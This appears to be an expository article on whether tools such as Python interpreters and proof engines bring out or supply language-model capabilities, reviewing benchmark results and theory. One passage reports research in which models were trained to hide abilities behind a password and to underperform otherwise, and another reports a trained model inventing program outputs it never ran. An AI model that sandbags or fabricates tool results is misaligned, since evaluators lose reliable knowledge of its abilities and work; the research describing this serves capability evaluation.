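# Capability Elicited by Tools and Capability Supplied by Tools

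## What it means for a tool to bring out or to supply a capability

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers now routinely connect such models to tools, which are things outside the model that it can call during a task to get a result, such as an interpreter that runs code, a search engine, or a file for notes. Models often score higher on tests when they have tools. This may be because the model already had the ability and the tool removed an obstacle, or because the tool did work that the model could not have done. Which explanation we accept affects what we can infer from a score about future models, and whether we attribute a dangerous ability to the model or to the larger system around it.

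A model that plans well might start a long job by writing a sensible list of twenty steps. But if the software that runs it keeps only the most recent pages of text, the list might drop out of view by step nine, and the model would begin to repeat work. With a file to copy the list into, the model could finish the job, even though the file would contain only what the model wrote.

Suppose a user asks a model for the SHA-256 hash of a sentence. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length through a long series of operations on bits, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole string. Without tools, the model writes a plausible but incorrect string of 64 characters. With an interpreter, it writes two lines of Python and copies the correct value from the output. The score goes from failure to success, as it did with the notes file, but here a program computes the hash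 instead of the model.

The notes file is an example of *elicited capability*, which is success that rests on competence the model already had and the tool only allowed it to use. The hash is an example of *supplied capability*, which is success that rests on computation, information, storage or action that the tool provides and the model could not replace within its budget. Most real cases are less clear than these two, and whether a capability counts as supplied depends heavily on the model's budget.

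### Models, budgets and scores

A language model is built around a mathematical function with a very large number of fixed values, called parameters or weights. The function takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, and the function runs again on the longer list. The maximum length of the list is called the context window, and text outside it does not affect what comes next. A token budget is the number of tokens the model may produce on a task, including any written reasoning.

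The harness is the software around the model. It controls what the model sees and ends the task. A tool call is text the model writes in an agreed format; the harness detects it, runs the program and adds the result to the context window. Developers often teach models to make such calls through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

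The simplest measure of what a tool contributes is the *tool gap*, which is a model's accuracy with the tool minus its accuracy without it. If a model solves 50 of 100 problems alone and 65 with an interpreter, the tool gap is 15 points. The tool could have produced this gap by bringing out a capability the model already had or by supplying one it lacked. The gap can also hide losses, since the model may have solved 25 new problems and failed 10 that it solved alone. It therefore helps to look at the solved set, meaning the particular problems a system gets right, as well as the total.

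Another useful measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.05, fifty attempts include a success about 92% of the time. When p is zero, the chance stays at zero however many attempts are made. So if a model solves the same problems within a hundred attempts without an interpreter as it solves in one attempt with it, that is some evidence of elicitation.

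A correct answer among several attempts is weaker evidence of capability where guessing is easy. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing has a pass@10 of about 94%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which examines what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning, accounts for lucky guesses by setting two thresholds on the probability of success under a limited computing budget. A problem is practically impossible for the model if that probability is below the lower threshold, which is tiny, reliably solvable if it is above the higher one, and uncertain if it is in between. A tool that makes an uncertain problem reliably solvable has probably done something different from a tool that lifts a problem out of the practically impossible range. Where to put the thresholds remains a choice. Ordinary sampling gives every token some probability, however small,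 so "the model cannot do this" always means that it cannot do it within some number of attempts.

### Four things a tool can supply

An interpreter carries out computations for a model. The model already has the capability if it can carry out the same steps in writing, correctly and within its token budget. Adding two three-digit numbers is well within that limit. SHA-256 takes more than two thousand operations on 32-bit numbers, even for a short text, and a mistake in one operation makes later ones wrong. A model that got each operation right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake in about one run out of ten, and at 99% it would almost never finish without one. Whether the interpreter elicits or supplies the capability therefore depends on the model's error rate and token budget, and the answer can change as models improve. Hash functions are far enough beyond what models can compute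 in writing that theorists have used them in a formal proof about what interpreters add.

A search engine supplies information. A model already has a fact if it can state it when the question is worded differently, or in some reasonable share of repeated attempts. It cannot already know about events after its training or the contents of a private file. Using a fact is a separate matter, and *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, proposes a way to measure it. For a task that depends on earlier steps, *natural capability* is the success rate when the researchers supply nothing, and *intrinsic capability* is the success rate when they insert correct results for those steps. They also insert false results to see how much these lower the success rate. A model with a natural capability of 30% and an intrinsic capability of 80%, for example, can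 usually do the final step but usually lacks the earlier results it needs. A search engine that closes this gap supplies the facts and elicits the reasoning in the same call, so it makes little sense to give the whole success one label.

Storage can also either elicit a capability or supply one. The model that forgot its plan could have managed without a file by copying the list forward every few pages, if its budget had room for the copying. In that case the file elicits a capability the model already had. If the notes for a job are longer than the context window, copying cannot help, and the file supplies the storage, though the model still does the planning. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, is a real example, because the same model has played it with and without access to its earlier reasoning.

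The remaining thing a tool can supply is action, such as sending a message, deleting a file or moving a robot arm. A model that produces only text can't do these things by itself. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that the actions open to such a model are those that text can carry out, and that an action is available to the degree that the model is likely to produce a string that counts as performing it. Without the tool, then, the model may still be able to produce the right command. To check, an evaluator can ask for the command with no tool connected and have a person run it. But if the person runs one command and returns nothing, the test would miss part of the tool's benefit, because actions usually also give the model information, such as the error message from a program it ran.

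### The same question about people

Psychologists and educators debated a version of this distinction well before language models. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works in partnership with it, from effects *of* it, which the person keeps afterwards. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the partnership with a pianist who plays more rhythmically with a metronome; the corresponding effect of the metronome would be steadier playing once it has stopped. Salomon and colleagues held that both kinds of effect depend on the person's mindful engagement. They also asked whether intelligence is a property of the individual or of the joint system, and gave two answers, one based on the partnership's improved performance and the other on what the learner retains.

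The tool gap is an effect with a tool. A pianist who practises with a metronome changes during the practice, but a language model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it uses a tool, and a lasting effect on them requires further training. Elicited and supplied capability are both effects with a tool, so they are not new names for the older pair of terms. They differ in where the success came from while the tool was in use.

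In 1991, the psychologist Donald Norman gave the name "cognitive artifacts" to man-made devices that hold, show or process information for their users. He distinguished two views of them. To an outside observer, the device seems to amplify the person's abilities. From the person's own point of view, the device changes the task and leaves their abilities as they were. A calculator, for example, changes the task from doing arithmetic to pressing the right keys and reading a display, without making the user better at arithmetic.

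Norman, in *Things that make us smart*, gives an example in which the artifact does no computation. Two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, never reusing one, and the first to hold three digits that sum to 15 wins. Player A has 8, 4 and 5; player B has 2 and 3 and must move. Most people find it laborious to choose B's move. If the digits are written in a square, with 4 3 8 in the top row, 9 5 1 in the middle and 2 7 6 at the bottom, every row, column and diagonal sums to 15. The game is then tic-tac-toe, and B can see at once that A holds two squares of a diagonal and that 6 will block it.

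The square turns a problem of arithmetic and memory into a visual one, which people are good at. It gives B neither the answer nor any fact about the opponent, so it is a nearly pure case of elicitation. Norman adds that the arithmetic version is easier for a computer, because with the square a program would have to work out whether marks lie on a straight line. Whether a tool elicits or supplies a capability therefore depends on the task and the user as well as the tool. Norman also remarks that a book is a cognitive tool only for those who can read. Similarly, the interpreter in the hash example required a model that could write two correct lines of Python, so some elicitation occurs even when a tool supplies nearly all the work.

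### Does trying include calling the tool?

The claim that competence is "already in the model" assumes an account of what it is for a model to have a capability. Harding and Sharadin offer the most careful one. They define the model as the core function with its parameters and architecture, and treat everything else, from the prompt and the sampling procedure to content filters and plug-ins, as background conditions of the test. They then adapt an old idea from the philosophy of ability, that a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. In their version, a model is able to do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across test questions when its output is best explained by its being directed at X.

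Harding and Sharadin use the clause about explanation to stand in for "trying", and they do not claim that models try in any richer sense. The clause excludes accidental successes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test has two parts. The output should change when the evaluator makes a relevant change, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same after an irrelevant one, such as writing "plus" for the sign. The model told to answer 57 fails the first part.

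A model with an interpreter is a problem for this account. The hash it reports changes when the sentence changes but not when the request is reworded, so the output passes the test. Plug-ins count as background conditions, and the definition requires only that the model succeed under *some* background conditions. Read literally, then, the definition implies that the model has the ability to compute SHA-256 hashes, which the example seemed to rule out.

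Harding and Sharadin provide two ways to resist crediting the model with hashing when it gets the hash from an interpreter. The first is to exclude rigged conditions, such as a prompt in which the model succeeds just by repeating information that the user has given it. Copying a value that an interpreter has returned looks much the same. The second is to test, in their style, whether the model was hashing or relaying, by having the interpreter return a false hash. If the model reports the false value, its output was directed at relaying what the tool returned, not at hashing.

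Harding and Sharadin also regard the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention. A feature that evaluators hold fixed across all tests of a model may count as part of it, and sufficiently complex scaffolding may create a new model. On this view, the ability to hash is real and belongs to the larger system made up of the model and its interpreter. They also describe the reverse case, in which a model has an ability that the larger system lacks. If a perfect content filter blocks every harmful output, the system loses the harmful ability but the model inside it does not.

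Calling a tool seems to be part of the model's attempt at a task, since the model writes the call, and not using an available calculator would be a failure on its part. The program's work after the call is separate. When a model uses an interpreter to hash a sentence, it has the ability to obtain the hash with an interpreter, but the ability to compute the hash should be credited to the system as a whole, because the model could not have produced the result without the tool. Much of the disagreement over tool scores arises because it is unclear which of these abilities a test is meant to measure.

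### How researchers know that an ability was there

Without independent evidence of a hidden ability, no result could refute the claim that "the model could do it all along." One way to get this evidence is to plant an ability and hide it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Because the researchers know what each model can do with the password, they can measure how much of that ability a technique recovers without it. They also made hidden abilities that are harder to recover, using circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when the ability would be used.

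On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the true ability of both kinds of model, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning (a further, smaller round of training) recovered the skill from the circuit-broken models. This result is a problem for the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), which calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training. An evaluator without the password who applied that rule to the circuit-broken models would have declared their coding skill absent, although Hofstätter and colleagues knew it was present. Skills hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than those that ordinary training leaves dormant, but the experiment still shows that failure to elicit a capability is poor proof that the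 model lacks it.

If fine-tuning is allowed as a means of elicitation, however, it must be distinguished from teaching, because enough training can put almost any skill into a model. Harding and Sharadin suggest that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence of prior ability, and that the amount of computation required might measure how hard the ability is to elicit. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* quantifies a related idea by limiting how many parameters the training may change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a model with only its initial training on text and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows, and this pattern held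 across tasks, model sizes and model families.

One way to judge whether an intervention brings out a capability or supplies it is to measure how much information it adds. A hundred 16-bit values hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text, which is too little to contain a course in mathematics. If so small a change produces a large gain on problems the model has not seen, most of what solves those problems must already have been in the model, and the change helped the model use it.

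A low count could also mean that the skill is quick to learn. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses control models to check for this. The method trains a random fraction of a model's parameters for 100 steps, scores the behaviour every ten steps, and divides each score by the score the same model reaches when all its parameters are trained. It then compares the result with that of models of similar size which, as far as the researchers know, do not have the behaviour. Fast learning is evidence that the suspect model already had the behaviour only if the controls learn more slowly.

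Applied to tools, the criterion handles the notes file well, because the file returns only what the model wrote. It fails on the hash. A SHA-256 value is 256 bits long, much less than the 1,600 bits of the fine-tuning example, yet it is the entire answer. A fine-tuned parameter has to serve for every problem in the test, so a hundred of them cannot hold a thousand separate answers, while a tool returns something new for each problem. An evaluator could add up the returns over the whole test, which would give 256,000 bits for a thousand hashes and restore the expected verdict. But the same help can be delivered in fewer bits. The complete instructions for SHA-256 fit in a few thousand characters and are the same for every problem, and a capable model may well have memorized them. In the strict sense, the hash then contains no new information, since the sentence and the instructions determine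 it. The model lacks the capacity to carry out two thousand operations without a mistake, which a count of bits does not measure. For an interpreter, the relevant quantity is the number of steps it saves, compared with the number the model could have written out correctly within its own budget.

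## Mathematics with a Python interpreter

Mathematical word problems let researchers vary how many steps an interpreter saves a model. Solving one requires setting up the right calculation and then carrying it out. Larger numbers make the calculation harder to carry out but barely change how hard it is to set up. If the tool gap grows with the size of the numbers, the interpreter is probably supplying computation.

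### Letting a program do the arithmetic

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan et al., 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma et al., 2022) prompted language models to answer word problems by writing Python programs. Both papers mainly used Codex, which OpenAI had trained on code. They compared this method with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model writes out its reasoning, including the arithmetic, before it answers.

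One of the problems in *PAL* concerns a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many loaves are left? In the chain-of-thought answer, the model adds 93 and 39 to get 132, then writes 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. When the prompt asks for a program, the model writes something like this:

```
loaves_baked = 200
loaves_sold = 93 + 39
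loaves_returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - loaves_sold + loaves_returned
```

The interpreter runs the program and returns 74, which is correct.

The arithmetic in the first answer was correct, since 200 − 132 − 6 is 62. The model's mistake was to subtract the returned loaves instead of adding them, and Python would have computed the same wrong answer from a program with that mistake. So if the program helped here, it helped the model set up the problem. Gao and colleagues found that meaningful variable names were critical to the method, which fits this reading. This part of the gain is elicited, even though the method uses an interpreter.

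To measure the other part, Gao and colleagues made a harder version of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems in which about half of the numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8. In the harder version, GSM-Hard, they replaced one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. Codex's chain-of-thought score fell from 65.6% to 23.1% (the paper's text gives 20.1%), while its score with programs fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%. They then compared 25 pairs of chain-of-thought answers, each pair answering the same question with small and large numbers. In 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical, so the arithmetic was the main problem. The drop of about 11 points in the score with programs must have another cause, because Python adds seven-digit numbers as easily as single digits. Presumably the unusual numbers led Codex to write worse programs.

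Both groups also sampled 40 answers to each question and took the most common one, which gives another way to look at the gap.

| Test (Codex) | Written reasoning | Program run by Python | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one answer (Gao and colleagues) | 65.6% | 72.0% | 6.4 |
| GSM8K, vote over 40 answers (Gao and colleagues) | 78.0% | 80.4% | 2.4 |
| GSM-Hard, one answer (Gao and colleagues) | 23.1% | 61.2% | 38.1 |
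| FinQA, one answer (Chen and colleagues) | 40.4% | 64.5% | 24.1 |
| FinQA, vote over 40 answers (Chen and colleagues) | 44.4% | 68.1% | 23.7 |

On GSM8K, voting removes more than half of the gap. Codex could usually do the arithmetic, and voting corrects occasional mistakes about as well as an interpreter does. Voting makes almost no difference on FinQA, whose questions about financial text and tables often involve numbers in the millions, even though Chen and colleagues accepted written answers that were off by up to 0.1%. With the same model and interpreter, the gain is therefore mostly elicited on GSM8K and mostly supplied on FinQA.

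Chen and colleagues also tested Codex with a calculator that corrected the equations in its written reasoning. This raised its GSM8K score from 63.1% to 65.4%, whereas writing full programs raised it to 71.6%. It is uncertain how much of the larger gain comes from correct arithmetic and how much from better set-up. The calculator added only 2.3 points, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rigid way they applied it, which missed many errors. The model's own contribution is clearer, since CodeGen, a smaller open model, scored between 8% and 13% with the same interpreter.

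### Who executes the program?

Gao and colleagues tested whether the gain came from writing code rather than from running it. They gave Codex prompts whose worked examples contained both a program and its answer, so Codex had to write the program and state the result itself, without running anything. It solved 23.2% of GSM8K this way, against 72.0% when Python ran the program.

This ablation separates the format of the reasoning from its execution, and it shows that the format alone is not enough. It doesn't show that Codex was unable to do the calculations. The prompts asked for the result immediately after the program, which left no room for intermediate values, and the same model solved 65.6% of the problems when it could work through them in sentences. Codex could do most of the arithmetic in writing but could not do it in one leap. (Some later models have had special training in predicting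 what a program will return.)

*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) splits the execution of a program between a Python interpreter and the model. A program that counts the sarcastic remarks in an essay, for example, needs a function that detects sarcasm, which is hard to write. The model writes the program anyway and calls the function as if it existed. The harness then runs the program line by line in Python. When Python can't run a line, the model predicts what it would have returned, and the harness stores that value among the variables and continues. In this example, the model judges which remarks are sarcastic and Python counts them. The method scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, which was 12 points above chain-of-thought prompting.

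### A proof that tools can supply

Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to alternate between text and code while solving a problem. They call this alternation tool-integrated reasoning. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) set out to prove that it extends what a language model can do.

Lin and Xu's argument is about trajectories. A trajectory is the complete record of an attempt at a problem, including anything a tool returned. A model's *support* on a problem is the set of trajectories that have a probability above zero under the model. Lin and Xu start from a theorem by Fang Wu and colleagues, who showed that reinforcement learning on text alone cannot add trajectories to the starting model's support. It can only make some trajectories more likely and others less likely. Wu and colleagues call this limit an "invisible leash".

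Sampling gives almost every string some tiny probability, so Lin and Xu work mainly with the *empirical support*, the set of trajectories whose probability is at least some threshold ε. Their first theorem states that, for some threshold and some family of problems, a model without tools has a strictly smaller empirical support than the same model with a tool.

The proof has two halves. A model with a tool can always decline to call it, so anything the text-only model can write, the model with the tool can write too. To show that the model with the tool can also do something more, Lin and Xu use a random oracle. This is an imaginary black box that answers each new question with a string of m random bits and always gives the same answer when the question is repeated. It is an idealized version of a hash function such as SHA-256. Take a problem whose solution must contain the oracle's answer.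 A model that can call the oracle copies the answer down. A model that can't call it has to guess all m bits, so for a correct trajectory y*,

probability of y* without the tool = (probability of y* with the tool) × 2^−m.

If the model with the tool succeeds half the time and m is 256, the text-only model succeeds with a probability of about 4 × 10^−78. Any sensible threshold falls between these two probabilities.

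The first half of this proof is looser than the second. Lin and Xu argue it for plain support, and it shows only that a model with a tool *could* ignore the tool. A model that has learned to use Python on every problem may give a good text-only solution less probability than before, possibly less than ε. Training with a tool can therefore make a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before, as well as able to solve new ones.

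The oracle also differs from an interpreter in that nobody can work out a random oracle's answer by thinking, whereas a model with a large enough budget could in principle carry out the instructions it gives to Python itself.

Lin and Xu address this with a second argument, based on token budgets. They group trajectories by the algorithm they carry out, so a Python loop and a written account of the same loop count as one strategy. A strategy is in a model's *feasible support* under a budget of B tokens if the model can carry it out in at least one way that uses no more than B tokens, counting the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool. Suppose the strategy is to check every number from 1 to 10 million. In code, this is a loop of two or three lines, which takes a few dozen tokens however high the loop counts. In text, the model has to write "for n = 1",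 then "for n = 2", and so on. At ten tokens per check, that takes 100 million tokens, far more than the 16,384 Lin and Xu allowed in their experiments.

The same is true of other algorithms. One library call solves a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, while a written solution would have to list a million coefficients before eliminating any unknowns. Since the written solution gets longer as the problem grows and the code does not, for any budget B there is a problem size at which the strategy is feasible only with the tool. This is the second theorem, and it makes precise the idea that a tool supplies what a model cannot replace within its budget.

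However, feasible support is a set of strategies, while benchmarks count solved problems. Writing out every step of a loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 10 million would far exceed any text budget, but the formula N(N + 1)/2 gives the same total in one line. The theorems prove that an interpreter can supply capability, but they don't establish how much of any measured gain came from the interpreter, because a model without Python may reach the same answer by another route.

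### Which problems the interpreter added

Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about 8 billion parameters, to reason with Python. They tested it on 60 problems from two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on Omni-MATH-512, which has 512 very hard competition problems that a program can grade. Each model made 256 attempts at every problem.

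On Omni-MATH-512, the model with Python solved 82.0% of the problems at least once, and the text-only model solved 68.4%. Lin and Xu found that the model with Python solved 15.4% of the problems (about 79) that the text-only model never solved, and failed on 1.8% (about 9) that the text-only model did solve. These losses are few, but they show that adding Python didn't only add to the set of problems the model solved.

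However, the model without Python solved 51.5% of Omni-MATH-512 within eight attempts (pass@8), about the same as the 51.3% it solved in a single attempt with Python. So for a large share of the problems, the model already had the capability and Python made it dependable. With Python, the share of problems that the model solved in more than three quarters of its attempts rose from 28.5% to 43.8%, so many problems moved from uncertain to reliable by the two thresholds described earlier.

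The 79 new problems look more like supplied capability, though the evidence is weaker than "never solved" suggests. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has roughly an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of those problems may have been within reach. The text-only curve was also still rising, gaining 2.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts, compared with 1.9 for the curve with Python. On AIME, where the text-only model already did well, the gap shrank with more attempts. By 256 attempts it had fallen from 16.6 points to 10 on the 2025 problems, a difference of three problems, and from 15 points to 6.7 on the 2024 problems, a difference of two.

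Lin and Xu tested whether Python helped only on problems that called for heavy computation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, read each Omni-MATH-512 problem with the idea of its solution and rate from 1 to 5 how well the problem suits an algorithm. A 5 is a textbook programming exercise, a 2 has an algorithm that exists in theory but is impractical, and a 1 is purely abstract. Python's advantage was largest on the problems that suit algorithms best, but the model with Python was still about 9 points ahead at 256 attempts on problems rated 2.5 or lower.

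They take this as evidence that the interpreter does more than calculate. That may be right, but the rating depends on the solution given to Gemini. A problem with an elegant abstract solution may also have a clumsy numerical solution that a model with Python can find.

Reading the transcripts, Lin and Xu identified three ways in which the model uses code. Sometimes it reasons its way to a calculation and then runs it. In their example, a polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of length b and fits inside a circle of radius a + b, and the task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists with a and b different. The model writes x for a/(a + b) and derives the equation

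m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π.

It then has Python look for a solution between 0 and 1 for each of the 10,000 pairs, and gets 940.

Lin and Xu say that strategies of this kind are out of reach for a text-only model in any practical context window. That's true of the loop, but the problem has a short solution by hand. The left side of the equation is close to nπ/6 when x is close to 0, and close to mπ/6 when x is close to 1. So there must be a solution in between whenever one of m and n is less than 6 and the other is greater. There are 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 such pairs, and the shape of the curve rules out the others. A text-only model wouldn't need many tokens for this solution, but it would have to notice it, which is hard, so Python replaced an insight here as well as a long calculation.

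In other transcripts, the model uses code to explore. One problem asks for the largest number λ with a certain property. The model gets √3 from a simple case worked out in text, uses Python to find the roots of several other polynomials, and then proves the result with algebra. Lin and Xu describe the numerical results as support for the first guess. The transcript is less clear, since the model had √3 before its first call to Python and writes more than once that the output isn't helping. In the last and simplest pattern, the model already has a method and uses code for a tedious calculation, such as finding the perimeter of a triangle from coordinates.

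### Separating the tool from the training

Lin and Xu's comparison has a confound. The model with Python had gone through reinforcement learning, while the caption of the pass@k figure describes the text-only model simply as Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model with the same method and plotted its accuracy during training, but the pass@k comparison doesn't appear to include it. The appendix has one column for each system, "TIR" and "Pure Text", and no third column for a trained text-only model. Some of the 15.4% may therefore come from the training.

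Lin and Xu's comparison can be partly defended. Earlier work by Yang Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on text improves a model's first attempt but doesn't widen the range of problems it can solve, so the untrained model catches up with the trained one, and often overtakes it, when both get many attempts. If the same holds for Qwen3-8B, the untrained model is a strong baseline at 256 attempts and the comparison is fair, but the evidence for this comes from other models.

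Bai, Min and colleagues, in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, ran the missing control on a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They tested four versions on AIME: untrained with text, untrained with code, trained on text, and trained with code. Code had higher pass@k than text, which is good evidence that the interpreter matters independently of the training. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, report the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Both papers plot the results as curves without giving exact figures.

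The curves also conflict with Lin and Xu's claim that training with a tool raises the whole pass@k curve and avoids the usual narrowing of the range of problems a model can solve. In the four-way comparison, the trained models again lost their lead as the number of attempts grew, and the untrained models matched or passed them. Lin and Xu would not have seen this, because they never gave the untrained Qwen3-8B an interpreter in their pass@k test. Most likely, the interpreter widens the range of problems a model can solve at all, and training makes the model solve them more often on the first attempt.

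Lucky guesses could inflate all these figures. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Deng and colleagues checked a random sample of correct answers by hand and found that valid reasoning supported most of them.

Bai and colleagues also broke the gains down by subject. Code helped a great deal in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but very little in geometry, where setting up the problem is harder than computing the result. This suggests that the benefit doesn't extend to every kind of problem. It doesn't directly contradict Lin and Xu's result, though, because they sorted problems by how well they suit algorithms rather than by subject.

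An interpreter also returns error messages. Of the correct answers from Bai and colleagues' trained model, 39% included code that failed to run, and in some of these the model read the error and fixed the program. In 36% of the incorrect answers, all the code ran without error but the logic was wrong. Bai and colleagues suspect that the lack of errors made the model less likely to question its logic.

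Their comparison of token use comes closest to the question of budgets. On two AIME papers and OlymMATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems, the model with Python averaged 34.4% and used about 1,700 tokens per answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same starting model on long written solutions, averaged 44.7% without any tool but used about 13,800 tokens, eight times as many. The written solutions came from a much stronger model and may have taught it some mathematics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing tool calls with more tokens. Even so, it suggests that reasoning in text, with many more tokens, could replace much of what Python gave this small model.

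### Scores with and without Python in 2026

By 2026, many models write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which leaves less for an interpreter to add. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on BeyondAIME, a set of competition problems, with and without Python. Two of them, the "Thinking" models, were trained to reason at length.

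| Model | Without Python | With Python | Tool gap | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3% | 50.3% | −4.0 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0% | 58.0% | −8.0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3% | 39.5% | −11.8 | 1.38 |

All three gaps are negative. The smallest could be chance over a few hundred attempts, but the other two are less likely to be. The thinking models hardly ever called Python, so Python cannot have misled them, and merely being offered the tool seems to have disrupted their reasoning. (A later section covers calculators that lower scores.) These figures measure the effect of offering Python, not how much it could help a model that used it well.

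One of the rare interpreter calls shows how little a late call can help. Qwen3-30B-Thinking had to count arrangements up to symmetry, using a formula that must give a whole number. Its reasoning in text produced 75.625, a clear sign of a mistake. It then wrote one short program with the same faulty assumptions. The program rounded the result down without a warning, and the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

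Cheng and colleagues then taught the 4-billion-parameter model to use Python by fine-tuning it on solutions from a stronger model. They picked problems that the stronger model solved much more often with Python than without. After this training, the student scored 53.5% on BeyondAIME with Python and 34.1% without it. Nearly all of this 19.4-point tool gap comes from damage to the student's text-only reasoning, since it had scored 54.3% without tools before the training. An evaluator who saw only the two scores from after the training would overestimate how much Python supplies. When the trained student had no interpreter, it wrote programs anyway, made up their output, and ran out of tokens in 44% of its attempts.

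Mixing ordinary written solutions into the training data fixed most of this. The student then scored 53.0% with Python and 49.0% without. Its score with Python barely changed, but the gap fell from 19.4 points to 4. On the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, by contrast, the same kind of training raised the score with Python from 58.3% to 78.3%. Cheng and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, and report 96.7% on AIME 2025 for the finished 4-billion-parameter model and 99.2% for the 30-billion-parameter one.

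When scores are this high, the gap can only be small, so a small gap doesn't show that the model has stopped needing the tool. For example, in Chen and colleagues' older tests on GSM8K, programs raised Codex from 63.1% to 71.6% and GPT-4 from 92.0% to 97.2%. The gap shrank from 8.5 points to 5.2, but programs reduced Codex's failures by 23% and GPT-4's by 65%, so by that measure Python helped the stronger model more.

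A tool gap may shrink because the model has learned to do the calculations itself, because the test has become too easy, or because the model has the tool but doesn't call it. Counting tool calls identifies the third case. Using larger numbers, as Gao and colleagues did, can distinguish the first two. If the model has learned to do the calculations, the gap should stay small when the numbers grow to seven digits, whereas the gap for Codex grew sixfold.

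## Olympiad geometry: what the proof engine solves alone

A geometry proof engine takes a problem as input and can solve some problems without a language model. Researchers can therefore measure a *tool-only baseline*, the tool's score when it runs without the model or with a trivial substitute for it. The Python experiments could not include this baseline, because the interpreter does nothing until someone writes a program for it.

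*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known system of this kind, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. It combines a proof engine with a small language model to solve geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high-school students.

### An engine that deduces and a model that adds points

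The engine has two parts. The first, a deductive database, holds rules of the form "if these statements are true, so is that one" and applies them to the known facts about a figure until no new facts appear. The second, which does algebra, turns equalities between angles, ratios or lengths into linear equations and looks for further equalities that follow. Given a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for example, it derives b = d, because both equal half of a + c. The two parts take turns until neither adds a new fact, which usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes on ordinary processors.

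The engine can reason only about points already in the figure. Many olympiad proofs need an auxiliary point, which the problem doesn't mention and the solver has to choose from infinitely many candidates. When the engine gets stuck, the language model proposes a point and the engine runs again.

Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.

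1. The engine starts from AB = AC, fails to reach the conclusion and stops.
2. The model proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has BD = DC. Triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD, so all three pairs of sides are equal, and the angles ABD and ACD must be equal too.
4. Since D lies on the line BC, these are the angles at B and C in the original triangle, and the engine has its proof.

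The engine made every deduction, but it was stuck until the model wrote one line. This was partly because of the engine's rules, since an engine that could compare triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB, would prove the theorem without D. How much a system needs from its model therefore depends on how good the engine is.

The model also learned its skill from the engine. Trinh and colleagues generated random figures, ran the engine on them, and collected 100 million theorems with proofs. In 9 million of these, the proof used a point that the theorem didn't need to mention, and the model learned from those examples which points are worth adding.

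### The original ablation

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards. Their formal language could express about 75% of the IMO's geometry problems, but not inequalities, for example. They also ran the proof engine with less help.

| System | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Deductive database alone | 7 |
| Full engine, with algebra | 14 |
| Full engine, points from GPT-4 | 15 |
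| Full engine, points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
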